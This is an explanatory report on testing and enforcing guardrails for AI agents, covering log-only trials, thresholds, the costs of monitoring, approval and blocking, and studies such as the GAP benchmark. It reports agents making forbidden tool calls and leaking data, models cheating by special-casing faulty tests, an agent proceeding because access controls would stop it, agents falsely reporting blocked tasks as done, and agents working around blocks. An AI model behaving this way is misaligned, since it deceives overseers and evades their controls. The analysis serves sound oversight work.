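AWS calls the flip count the key signal for promotion and says that a sustained zero means the rule "will not block current traffic". This is true by definition for calls the engine has already evaluated, but its reliability for future calls depends on how many calls that is.

Let *f* be the true share of calls that the rule would flip. If the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* calls is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest flip rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero flips is the one for which this chance is 5%:

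(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For a large *n*, the solution is approximately

f = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 calls without a flip, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%, or three in 10,000. To get the limit down to one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 calls. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day would have to wait a month.

The calculation assumes that calls are independent, which is often wrong for agents. An agent may retry the same call fifty times, and a call that doesn't trigger the rule the first time usually won't trigger it on a retry. Suppose 200,000 calls came from 4,000 tasks. The formula gives a limit of 3/200,000, or 0.0015% of calls. Counting tasks instead is more cautious and gives a limit of 3/4,000, so up to 0.075% of tasks might include a call that the rule would block.

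Future calls must also resemble the ones in the test. What agents ask for can change with the season, and a new model or tool can change it suddenly, so a company should restart the count after introducing either.

Even a count of zero can be wrong, because AgentCore sometimes evaluates log-only rules only partly and may then leave out a match or a flip. It reports a separate count of these partial evaluations, and AWS suggests setting an alarm for when they persist.

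A rule that can never block anything also produces zero flips. This can happen if an employee types the wrong tool name or sets a threshold that no call can reach. The shop can check for this by sending a 900-dollar refund through a test account and confirming that the rule records a flip. It should use a dummy order, because a log-only rule won't stop the refund.

Each flip of a forbid rule is a call the rule would have stopped, but the count doesn't show whether stopping those calls would have been right. Ten flips could be ten fraudulent refunds or ten legitimate ones for broken washing machines, so someone has to review the calls.

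### What agents do after a block

A log-only test also can't show how an agent will respond to a block, or how the block will affect other rules. AgentCore's session history records a permitted action as a "response" once it completes, and a denied action as an "error". In one of AWS's examples, an agent may sell shares only if the history contains a response from the past hour approving the sale. Suppose a company tests a new rule that would block some of those approvals. In log-only mode, the approvals go through and the sales follow. Once the rule is active, the history records the blocked approvals as errors, so the existing rule blocks the sales too. The new rule's flip count includes the blocked approvals but not the sales blocked as a result.

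The software's explanation of a denial could also affect what the agent tries next. In the denial that Classmethod recorded under enforcement, the only explanation was that policy did not allow the call because of "no determining policies". An agent that received this text after asking for a $900 refund would not learn that there was a cap or that a person could approve an exception.

AgentCore attaches engines to gateways, so a company with two gateways could look for such effects by enforcing the rule on one, running it in log-only mode on the other, and comparing how the agents perform.

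### Choosing a threshold

Testing a guardrail rule must show which threshold best balances letting harmful calls through against blocking harmless ones. AWS recommends starting with a reasonable guess, such as 0.7, logging scores for days or weeks, and then comparing them with people's labels of the calls as harmless or harmful.

Suppose the shop's agents make 200,000 calls during the test, of which 20 are harmful. The shop compares a loose threshold, which flags more calls, with a strict one. The figures are invented:

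| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful calls caught, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Harmful calls missed | 2 | 6 |
| Legitimate calls flagged | 1,000 | 40 |
| Total calls flagged | 1,018 | 54 |
| Share of flagged calls that are harmful (precision) | 1.8% | 26% |
| Share of harmful calls caught (recall) | 90% | 70% |

At the loose threshold, the rule flags only 0.5% of legitimate calls, a rate similar to the one Anthropic measured for its classifier. Yet more than 98% of the calls it flags are legitimate. There are 9,999 legitimate calls for every harmful one, so even a small error rate produces many more false positives than true positives.

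The loose threshold catches four more harmful calls than the strict one but flags 960 more legitimate calls, or 240 for each extra harmful call caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed harmful call does compared with a flagged legitimate one, which neither precision nor recall measures.

The shop would find it hard to fill in this table, because nobody tells it which 20 calls were harmful. If it has no labelled calls, AWS advises labelling samples of calls with high scores (0.8 to 1.0), middling scores (0.4 to 0.7) and low scores (0 to 0.2). These samples leave out scores from 0.7 to 0.8, just above AWS's suggested starting point, so the shop should label some of those too.

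Sampling works well for estimating precision. The shop could have someone read all 54 calls above the strict threshold, or a few hundred of the 1,018 above the loose one. Sampling is a poor way to estimate recall because missed calls are so rare. At the loose threshold, the two missed calls are among 198,982 that the rule did not flag. An employee who read 500 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding either, and would almost certainly conclude that the rule missed nothing.

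The shop could instead estimate recall from past incidents or planted cases, like the ones OpenAI used to test its monitor, but it needs enough of them for a precise estimate. If the rule catches 18 of 20 cases, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

AWS's documentation is unclear about which scores the company will see. The recommended procedure relies on every request producing a score, but the description of the metric refers to a "matched" rule. If AgentCore reports scores only for calls above the threshold, a test with a threshold of 0.7 would not show calls that scored 0.5. Starting with a very low threshold avoids this problem, and it blocks no calls while the rule is in log-only mode.

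### What each mode costs

Once a rule has flagged a call, the company can log it, ask a person or block it. A simple calculation shows which is cheapest on average. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the flagged call is harmful.
- *H* is the cost of the harm if the call goes ahead.
- *B* is the cost of blocking a legitimate call.
- *r* is the cost of having a person review the call.
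- *h* is the share of harmful calls that the reviewer stops.
- *w* is the share of legitimate calls that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

(The letters *r* and *h* stood for lengths of time in the discussion of OpenAI and Anthropic's monitoring. Here they stand for a cost and a share.)

In monitor-only mode, every flagged call goes ahead. The company pays *H* when the call is harmful and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is

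pH

With an approval prompt, the company always pays for the review. It also pays for the harm that the reviewer lets through and the legitimate work that the reviewer refuses:

r + p(1 − h)H + (1 − p)wB

In enforce mode, no harmful call gets through, but the company pays *B* for every legitimate call it blocks:

(1 − p)B

Suppose the shop uses the loose threshold, so *p* is 0.018. A harmful call costs 5,000 dollars, a blocked legitimate call costs 20 and a review costs 2. For the reviewer, take *h* as 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment, and *w* as 0.03, since Claude Code users refuse about 3% of approval prompts. The costs per flagged call are then:

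- monitor-only: 0.018 × 5,000 = 90 dollars
- approval prompt: 2 + 0.018 × 0.864 × 5,000 + 0.982 × 0.03 × 20 = about 80 dollars
- enforce: 0.982 × 20 = about 20 dollars

Blocking is by far the cheapest option. Only 1.8% of the blocked calls are harmful (the rule's precision), but one harmful call costs as much here as 250 blocked legitimate ones. The prompt is only slightly better than logging because the reviewer approves most of the harmful calls.

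Different assumptions give different winners:

| Cost of harm (*H*) | Share of harm the reviewer stops (*h*) | Monitor-only | Approval prompt | Enforce |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 dollars | 13.6% | 90 | 80 | **20** |
| 5,000 dollars | 67% | 90 | 33 | **20** |
| 5,000 dollars | 90% | 90 | **12** | 20 |
| 500 dollars | 13.6% | **9** | 10 | 20 |
| 500 dollars | 90% | 9 | **3** | 20 |

If harm costs 500 dollars and the reviewer is no better than Anthropic's testers, monitor-only is cheapest, because occasional harm costs the shop less than interrupting so many legitimate calls. Monitor-only and enforcement cost the same when *p* equals *B*/(*B* + *H*). Blocking is therefore cheaper than monitoring alone when more than 0.4% of flagged calls are harmful if harm costs 5,000 dollars, or more than 3.8% if it costs 500 dollars.

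An attentive reviewer makes the prompt the best choice at either level of harm. When harm costs 5,000 dollars, the reviewer must stop more than about 81% of harmful calls for the prompt to be cheaper than blocking. The 67% row corresponds to an online game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, in which players decided whether to approve an agent's commands. The players did much better than Anthropic's testers but still fell short of 81%. They also knew what to look for, since the game was about spotting threats. The game's creator acknowledged that some commands were ambiguous because players lacked information about the computer's set-up, a problem that real reviewers may share.

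### Using two thresholds

The shop doesn't have to treat every flagged call alike. The strict threshold flags 54 calls, of which 14 are harmful. Between the two thresholds lie another 964 calls, of which only four are harmful. With harm at 5,000 dollars and the other costs as before, the cost per call in each group is:

| | 54 calls above the strict threshold | 964 calls between the thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|
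| Monitor-only | 1,296 | 21 |
| Approval prompt, reviewer stops 13.6% of harm | 1,122 | 21 |
| Approval prompt, reviewer stops 90% of harm | 132 | 5 |
| Enforce | 15 | 20 |

Above the strict threshold, blocking is clearly the best mode, and even a very good reviewer would do much worse. Between the thresholds, the three modes cost almost the same unless the reviewer is good. If the shop can find reviewers who stop 90% of harm, it would spend least by blocking the 54 calls and asking reviewers about the 964.

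Over the test period, this arrangement would cost about $15,300, including the two harmful calls that neither threshold catches. Blocking everything above the loose threshold would cost $30,000, and blocking only above the strict threshold would cost $30,800. The difference between the last two is too small to rely on, since one more harmful call would cost $5,000.

A single rule in AgentCore can only be set to active or log-only, so prompting a person for approval takes some extra work. A company can write a rule that denies the call until the session's history contains a person's approval, as in AWS's example of the share sale. The approval tool must actually reach a person, since the rule provides no check if the agent can approve its own request.

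### The cost of the test itself

Monitoring a rule before enforcing it avoids blocking legitimate work but lets harmful calls through. If the shop logged all 200,000 calls without blocking any, it would let through 18 harmful calls that the loose threshold could have stopped, at a cost of 90,000 dollars. Enforcing that threshold from the start would have cost 20,000 dollars in lost legitimate work. In hindsight, the test would have cost the shop 70,000 dollars more than immediate enforcement.

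The shop couldn't have known this beforehand, and an untested rule might have blocked 50,000 calls instead of 1,000. But the example shows that a longer test is not always safer. When harm is expensive, a company could test a strict rule briefly, start enforcing it and keep a looser version in log-only mode beside it. In the example, the looser rule would match 1,018 calls but record only 964 flips, because the active rule would already block the other 54. The flips would be the additional calls that the looser threshold would stop, and staff could concentrate on reading those.

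### Assumptions behind the comparison

The formula for monitor-only mode assumes that nobody reads the logs in time to prevent harm. If the shop held refunds until midnight and an evening check stopped half of the harmful ones, each flagged call would cost 45 dollars instead of 90, plus the cost of the check and the delay.

The formula for enforcement assumes that a blocked agent doesn't cause the same harm in another way. If agents got around the block in a tenth of harmful cases, enforcement would cost about 29 dollars instead of 20. It would still be cheaper than the weak approval prompt unless agents got around about two-thirds of the blocks, assuming they never got around a person's refusal. If the alternative were a good reviewer, though, even a few workarounds could change which option is cheaper.

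The cost of a blocked legitimate call is the hardest number to estimate. It is close to zero if the agent finds a permitted way to finish the job on its next attempt, and much higher if a customer goes without money they need. An average can hide rare but serious cases, such as the patients in Philadelphia whose treatment was delayed by a drug alert. If *B* were 100 dollars instead of 20, enforcement would cost 98 dollars per flagged call, more than either of the other modes.

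The reviewer figures come from programming rather than refunds, and the 3% includes any prompts that users were right to refuse. A shop could measure both figures itself by mixing planted harmful refund requests and known legitimate ones into those its staff review.

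## An experiment with agents left alone, observed and blocked

A log-only test shows which calls a rule would stop, but not how an agent behaves once the rule blocks them. Researchers have to run the same tasks with and without the block to find that out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports such an experiment, called the GAP benchmark.

### How the experiment worked

In February 2026, the two researchers tested agents built on six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Newer models have replaced these, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

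The tasks came from six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, the agent had four or five mock tools that returned invented records containing planted personal data. Of the 17,420 usable results, 13,533 came from requests for something the agent was not allowed to do. The other 3,887 came from legitimate requests, which served as controls. Each task ran in three modes:

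- **Unmonitored:** no rules applied.
- **Observe:** software checked every tool call and logged breaches, but let the calls through. This is monitor-only mode.
- **Enforce:** software refused forbidden calls and sent the agent a denial message. It also removed personal data from what the tools returned.

The researchers used two main measures to compare the modes. A run counted as a forbidden attempt if the agent proposed at least one forbidden call, even if the software then blocked it. A run counted as a leak if the agent made a forbidden attempt and planted personal data also appeared in its written answer.

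### What changed between the modes

Silent observation made no detectable difference to how often agents attempted forbidden actions. The largest gap between the unmonitored and observe modes for any model was 2.7 percentage points, which is within chance variation. This was expected, because the agent received the same instructions, tools and results in both modes. The comparison confirms that the logging did not disturb the runs, but it can't show how agents behave when they know someone is watching.

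Enforcement did not detectably reduce forbidden attempts either. The largest difference was 4.5 points, which could again be due to chance. Each comparison had about 252 runs per group, enough to detect a difference of 10 to 13 points four times out of five, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

Leaks fell by between 6 points (Claude) and 31 points (GLM). Much of this drop occurred because blocked calls returned no data and the software removed personal data from other results. The agents tried to get the data about as often as before but obtained less of it.

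Enforcement did not stop every leak. With standard instructions, GLM leaked data in 57% of runs across all three modes. If it leaked equally often in the unmonitored and observe modes, enforcement cut its rate from about 67% to about 36%. Some of the remaining leaks may have come from permitted calls whose results contained personal data that the software failed to recognise.

The rules also flagged 147 of the 3,887 control runs, or 3.8%. DeepSeek accounted for 92 of these, and the rate for the other five models together was 1.7%. Not all the flags were clearly mistakes. In one control task, the user asked only for a logging setting. DeepSeek found it, then requested the entire configuration, which triggered the rule against exposing secrets. Blocking that second call would not have kept the user from getting the setting.

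### Why the design could hardly have shown deterrence

A block deters an agent if the agent expects it and therefore holds back. In this experiment, the agent learned of enforcement only when the software denied a call, and by then the run already counted as a forbidden attempt. Until then, the modes looked the same to the agent, except perhaps for missing data in the result of a permitted call. The chance of a first forbidden attempt should therefore have been almost the same in every mode.

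One attempt was enough to be counted, so nothing the agent did afterwards could change the count. Each run also started afresh, so an agent could not apply what it had learned from a denial to the next task. For these reasons, the experiment could not show whether blocking discourages further attempts, even with a larger sample.

The standard instructions in every mode also told the agent to read the reason and adjust if a call was denied. If this hint that some calls might fail had any deterrent effect, it applied equally to the unmonitored runs.

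In one run, the agent may even have been less careful because it expected controls. Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it, but decided to proceed and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It then requested four sets of live credentials. The software blocked the requests, but they would have succeeded in unmonitored mode. One run can't show how common this reasoning is, but this one is a reason to test whether agents take more risks when they believe something will stop them.

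### A test that could show deterrence

Researchers can test for deterrence by giving an agent a series of tasks and letting it remember earlier ones. Suppose each agent handles twenty refund requests in a row for an online shop, several of them above the cap. The software blocks refunds above the cap for half of the agents and only logs them for the other half. The researchers then count attempts to exceed the cap on the requests that follow each agent's first forbidden attempt. The comparison is fair because the two groups had the same experience up to that point. They should count retries of the same refund separately, since only a blocked agent has a reason to retry.

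The other way is to tell agents about the block in advance. This requires at least three groups: one told nothing, one told the rule, and one told both the rule and that software enforces it. Without the second group, an improvement in the third might come only from learning the rule.

Such a test would need more runs than the GAP benchmark had in each group. If *p* is the share of runs without a forbidden attempt and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, the number of runs per group is roughly

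n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p* at 30%, typical of several models in the benchmark, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,300 runs per group. The whole GAP experiment cost about $120 for some 17,500 runs. At that average price, two groups of 1,300 runs would cost about $18 for one model. Longer series of tasks would cost more.

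### What happens when agents know in advance

Nobody has run exactly this test on blocking, but three studies have told agents in advance that someone would check their work. In the first, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks with faulty tests that no correct program could pass. If the agent's program passed, it had cheated, usually by adding a special case for the faulty test. Ghosh ran the same 60 tasks with different additions to the instructions:

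| Added to the instructions | Tasks on which the agent cheated |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

The additions did not measurably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks, but the study included just 30 such tasks, so it could detect only large losses. When Ghosh repeated the "recorded" condition alongside a new baseline, the agent cheated on 6 tasks instead of 24.

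To check whether the agent would cheat where it believed nobody was looking, Ghosh also ran it with an extra tool that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. It cheated on only four of the 60 tasks, and never through that tool. The study could reliably detect a full return to the original level of cheating, but would probably have missed a return half that large.

The plain rule worked best, although it mentions no observer. Fear of detection therefore isn't needed to explain the results. A notice about recording may simply remind the model that cheating is wrong. Ghosh acknowledges that the data can't separate these explanations.

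In a similar experiment, reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran five models on 20 programming tasks, for a total of 600 runs. In half of the runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. This notice had no statistically significant effect on cheating after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, so the notice could not reduce their cheating. The other three models cheated in 65% to 86% of runs.

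Ozer and Nti later added a sentence saying that the written specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. None of the seven models they then tested cheated in any of 280 runs. They had not planned this comparison in advance, but chance is an unlikely explanation because some of the same models had cheated in most of their earlier runs.

Sonnet 5.5 cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's 60 tasks but on none of Ozer and Nti's. The tasks and instructions differed, so a company should be cautious about applying either result to its own agents.

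Observation can also increase the behavior it is meant to prevent. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents into 420 teams with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their tasks. Half of the teams were also told that a human auditor would read the chat, and those teams broke the rule about twice as often as the others. This is a guess, but the agents may have seen the chat as a way to tell a person about the faulty tests.

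The GAP benchmark also tested instructions, and they made far more difference than the choice of mode. One set told the agent to verify that each action was authorised and to explain its refusal if a request seemed to break privacy rules. Another encouraged it to use its tools freely. The table shows the share of runs with a forbidden attempt, across all three modes:

| Model | Standard instructions | Told to check authorisation | Encouraged to use tools |
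|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

The instruction to check authorisation worked largely by making agents avoid using their tools. GPT-5.2 made no tool calls in 22% of runs with the standard instructions and in 67% with the stricter ones. Making no tool calls is a good response to a forbidden request, but a company would need to check that its agents still complete legitimate work.

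Together, these studies suggest that telling an agent the rule works more reliably than telling it that someone is watching. Neither is a substitute for blocking forbidden actions. Even with the stricter instructions, GPT-5.2 attempted one in more than a quarter of runs.

An agent's words are also a poor guide to whether it obeyed. In 219 runs with the stricter instructions, the agent refused the request in its final answer after it had already attempted a forbidden call. Some of these agents may have looked at the data and then decided not to reveal it. But a monitor that read only the answers would have missed the attempts, so a company needs to log the tool calls.

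### What agents do after a denial

Cartagena and Teixeira noticed that some agents stopped when blocked, while others tried different tools or reported that they had finished the blocked task. They did not measure these responses. False reports are especially troublesome for a shop, because staff might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it was never sent.

Explaining a denial to an agent can change what it does next. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares a bare denial with one that gives the agent feedback about the missing requirement. Across five models, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%, for example by looking up the user or getting confirmation and then making the call properly.

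Even with an explanation, agents recovered from fewer than one in ten denials. Many of the denied actions may have had no permitted version, in which case giving up was correct. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback seems worth adding because it prevents pointless retries, but it does not remove all the drawbacks of blocking.

### Asking the agent to reconsider

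The GAP benchmark has no warn mode. The closest test of one comes from Du and colleagues, whose system, RATION, blocks breaches of firm rules but only warns the agent about unusual amounts of activity. It has three thresholds, two for tool calls and one for the amount of text processed, each set at the level that 95% of normal past runs stayed within. RATION compares each run only with past runs that had a similar purpose, such as booking travel or managing files. If there are fewer than 20 of these, it uses the highest value seen as the threshold. An agent that exceeds a threshold gets a warning to reread the user's request, then either drop the call or propose it again.

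Each warning raises the threshold by half. If the first threshold is T₀, the threshold after *k* warnings is

Tₖ = 1.5ᵏ × T₀

Suppose normal refund tasks need at most ten tool calls. The agent gets its first warning at the eleventh call, and the threshold rises to 15. Further warnings come at calls 16, 23, 34, 51 and 76. An agent that made 100 calls would get only six warnings, none of which would stop it for good. Raising the threshold keeps the system from interrupting a long but legitimate task at every step, but it also lets a persistent agent make more calls before the next warning each time it ignores one. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, pauses after repeated blocks.

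Some normal tasks will trigger warnings too. Each threshold is set so that up to 5% of past runs exceed it. With three thresholds, as many as 15% of similar runs could receive at least one warning. A warning disrupts the task less than a block because the agent can continue, but it uses computing time and may lead the agent to abandon a step it needed.

These warnings reduced successful attacks only on a set of tasks called AgentDyn, where the agent ran on an older model, GPT-4.1. Du and colleagues chose that model because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the set without any protection. The warnings made no difference on the telecoms tasks, which used GPT-5.4. A company with a current model may therefore gain less from the warnings than the AgentDyn figures suggest.

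The exact threshold seems to matter little. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 1.1% of runs with thresholds at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the highest value in any normal run. This may be because the attacks that got past the firm rules required far more activity than any normal task, which made them easy to spot by counting. An attack that needs only one permitted call, such as a payment to the wrong person, would not raise the counts enough to trigger a warning.

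RATION also helped when nobody was attacking the agent. In one test, a web page the user had asked for did not exist. Without protection, the agent acted unsafely in 10 of 12 runs, often by probing other addresses on the site that the user had not mentioned. With RATION, none of the runs were unsafe. In a second test, a website refused requests because the agent had sent too many, and RATION reduced unsafe runs from two of 18 to none. The agent still completed every task when the websites worked normally.

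These results are promising because the agents were overeager, like those in Anthropic's log of misbehaviour, and no attacker had misled them. But the samples are small. Even with no unsafe runs in 12, the true rate could be as high as 22%. The tests also used the whole system, so they don't show how much the warnings contributed.

To isolate the effect of warnings, researchers could run the same tasks under four conditions: no intervention, holding a call briefly without comment, asking the agent to reconsider, and blocking the call. Comparing the second and third conditions would show whether the message matters or any interruption has the same effect. The most useful measure would be how often agents propose a held call again, counted separately for harmful and legitimate calls. A good warning would make agents drop most harmful calls and repeat most legitimate ones.

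Such thresholds also depend on good records of past work. When Du and colleagues built the tool lists and thresholds from invented requests instead of the original ones, attack rates barely changed. But on one set of tasks, the share the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80% to 48%. A company could collect real records by first running its agents in monitor-only mode. It would have to remove runs in which the agent misbehaved, or the system would treat that behaviour as normal.

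## What companies report about their own agents

Several surveys in 2026 asked managers and security staff which rules their companies use for AI agents. Their answers suggest that companies rely on human approval more than on automatic blocking, and that many can't quickly find out what their agents have done.

### Fewer plans to drop human approval

The news site VentureBeat regularly surveys its readers and panel members about agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports answers from respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% said their organisations already let some changes to live systems through on automated test results alone, without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, 56% said so.

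The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations that deploy such agents. A random sample of 118 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, which Plumb describes as statistically significant. But neither sample was random, and a different group of people chose to take part each month, so the change may partly reflect who answered.

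People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, but this change can't explain the drop in willingness to do without human review. In July, 88% of them were willing to do without it, which was above average, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Instead, the proportion of them who were willing fell to 61%.

The 56% also combines the 32% of companies that already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were working towards it. The total could therefore fall because companies gave up their plans, even if none withdrew permission.

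The kind of change respondents had in mind is not entirely clear. Plumb writes about agents that deploy code or system changes. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), which reports on an earlier survey of 157 enterprises, refers to "agent changes", which could also mean new versions of the agents themselves. About two-thirds of the enterprises in that survey allowed such changes on the basis of automated tests alone or were working towards doing so.

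The surveys don't show why opinions shifted, but bad experiences with testing are a plausible reason. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed testing and then failed in front of customers in the past year. A company with one such failure in a hundred releases would count towards the 61%, so the figure doesn't measure how often tests miss problems.

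### Approving, logging and blocking

VentureBeat asked whether a person or an automated test approves a change. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, came closer to asking about the three modes. In January, it surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Of the respondents, 38% said an action outside an agent's scope needs human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and 11% said software blocks it automatically. The alliance's announcement doesn't include how the other 27% answered.

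Approval is therefore the most common of the three, but it does little to protect these companies if their reviewers are no more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

The 24% who log may be testing rules they will later enforce, or they may never enforce them. Finding out would take repeated checks of the same companies, like the daily scans of DMARC domains, rather than a single survey.

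### Seeing an action and stopping it

Three other surveys asked separately about companies' ability to see what agents do and their ability to stop them. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence Security. According to TechInformed, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, so some may have had little experience of running them. The security company Salt Security published its own survey, *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), which had more than 380 responses, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) covers the third, a VentureBeat survey about agents' spending.

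| Survey and sponsor | Responses | Seeing | Stopping |
|---|---:|---|---|
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 | 46% can't easily produce a full record of an agent's past 30 days | 32% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, automatically |
| Salt Security | over 380 | 16% can reconstruct an agent's previous day within minutes | 17.5% can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly |
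| VentureBeat, on spending | 107 | 21% rely only on monitoring after the fact | 30% use built-in limits, and 25% their own gateway |

Salt Security's survey suggests that few companies can fully trace what their agents do or stop them automatically. Only 12.5% of respondents can consistently trace what all their agents do from instruction to outcome, fewer than can stop an agent automatically. Many companies that think they are in monitor-only mode may have logs they can't use in time.

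In EMA's survey, 54.5% of respondents needed hours and manual work to detect and contain an out-of-scope action, which is too slow to cancel a refund that goes out immediately. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted. The others relied on methods such as standing permissions, which can block all refunds by an agent but can't easily catch one that is too large.

The VentureBeat figures may understate how many companies cannot stop runaway spending. Another quarter of respondents control costs by sending heavy work to cheaper models, which makes an agent's mistakes less expensive but doesn't stop them.

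All these figures are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, which can be wrong. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown one in the past year. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access. The sponsors have the opposite bias, because Token, Cequence and Salt Security sell products that address gaps in oversight and benefit when a survey finds large ones.

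The largest survey is less useful here because it doesn't separate monitoring AI from being able to stop it. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above 500 million dollars. The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, but doesn't say who paid for the survey. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. Those kinds include chatbots and predictive software, much of which would not count as agents. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of "visibility, control or agent permissions", which the survey counted as a single problem.

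### Three companies that use auto mode

Accounts from named companies give more detail than surveys, but the agent's supplier usually publishes them. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as Claude Code's new default and published *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), interviews with three satisfied customers.

Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, had begun building a similar system. In it, a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out. He now runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Nuro's engineers still use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Zhou also has Claude review colleagues' code, and he checks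 each review before it goes out.

At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, the team's own analysis found that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included at least one action that auto mode had denied. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without dragging on legitimate tasks". The figure doesn't establish either claim, because it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.996²⁶). One Gusto engineer said the blocks he saw made sense. When he works on live infrastructure, he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call himself.

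Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February, a month before auto mode was available. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, says that he and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session. He has set his to stop Claude from sending emails or Slack messages without him. He says it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without collecting data on what the agents do.

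At all three companies, someone personally checks actions that affect other people or live systems, which is sensible because such actions are often hard to undo. But Anthropic chose the customers, and the article gives no count of harmful actions before or after the change. None of the three companies describes first trying auto mode with blocking turned off. They relied on Anthropic's tests of the classifier, an option that isn't available to a company that writes its own rules.

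### Microsoft Purview

Microsoft Purview has all three modes. Its data loss prevention (DLP) policies look for sensitive information, such as credit card numbers, and control where people can send it. Microsoft's *Understand DLP policy deployment and simulation mode* describes how an administrator can introduce a policy:

- In simulation mode, Purview records what the policy would have caught and lets everything through.
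- In simulation mode with policy tips, it also shows users a warning when they are about to break the policy.
- Once the administrator turns the policy on, it can log the action ("audit only"), block it unless the user gives a reason ("block with override"), or block it outright.

A policy set to "audit only" blocks nothing, even when it is on. According to Microsoft's *Configure policy tips for DLP policies*, users can get past a block by reporting it as a false positive, if the administrator allows this. Purview logs these reports and the reasons users give, so the administrator gets examples of possible mistakes without having to search for them. Some users will probably report a false positive just to get their work done.

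According to Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode*, a simulation can run for up to 15 days, and its results are kept for 30. Simulation alerts appear on a separate tab, not in the usual alert console. This keeps test results apart from real incidents, but staff who watch only the console won't notice if a simulated policy detects a real leak.

Microsoft has also offered an option that turns a policy on automatically if nobody edits it within fifteen days of the simulation. This avoids the inertia that keeps many DMARC domains at "none", but it can start enforcing a policy before anyone has read the simulation results.

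### What remains when the user is an agent

Most of these steps assume that a person will read the warning. For agents on Agent 365, Microsoft's system for running custom agents, Microsoft lists only two DLP actions, audit and block. It doesn't list the middle step, a block that the user can override with a reason. The two actions apply to messages and files that pass between agents and people through Teams, email, OneDrive or SharePoint. Purview's audit logs also cover an agent's interactions with tools and other agents, but its DLP policies don't.

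Purview also doesn't notify the agent when it blocks an action, so the agent carries on without the feedback that reduced blocked calls in the LEANGUARD study. For example, if the online shop's agent emails a customer a refund confirmation that contains a full card number, Purview blocks the email, but the agent might still mark the customer as informed and close the case. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* tells administrators to send alerts to the agent's owner, who must work out what the block has disrupted.

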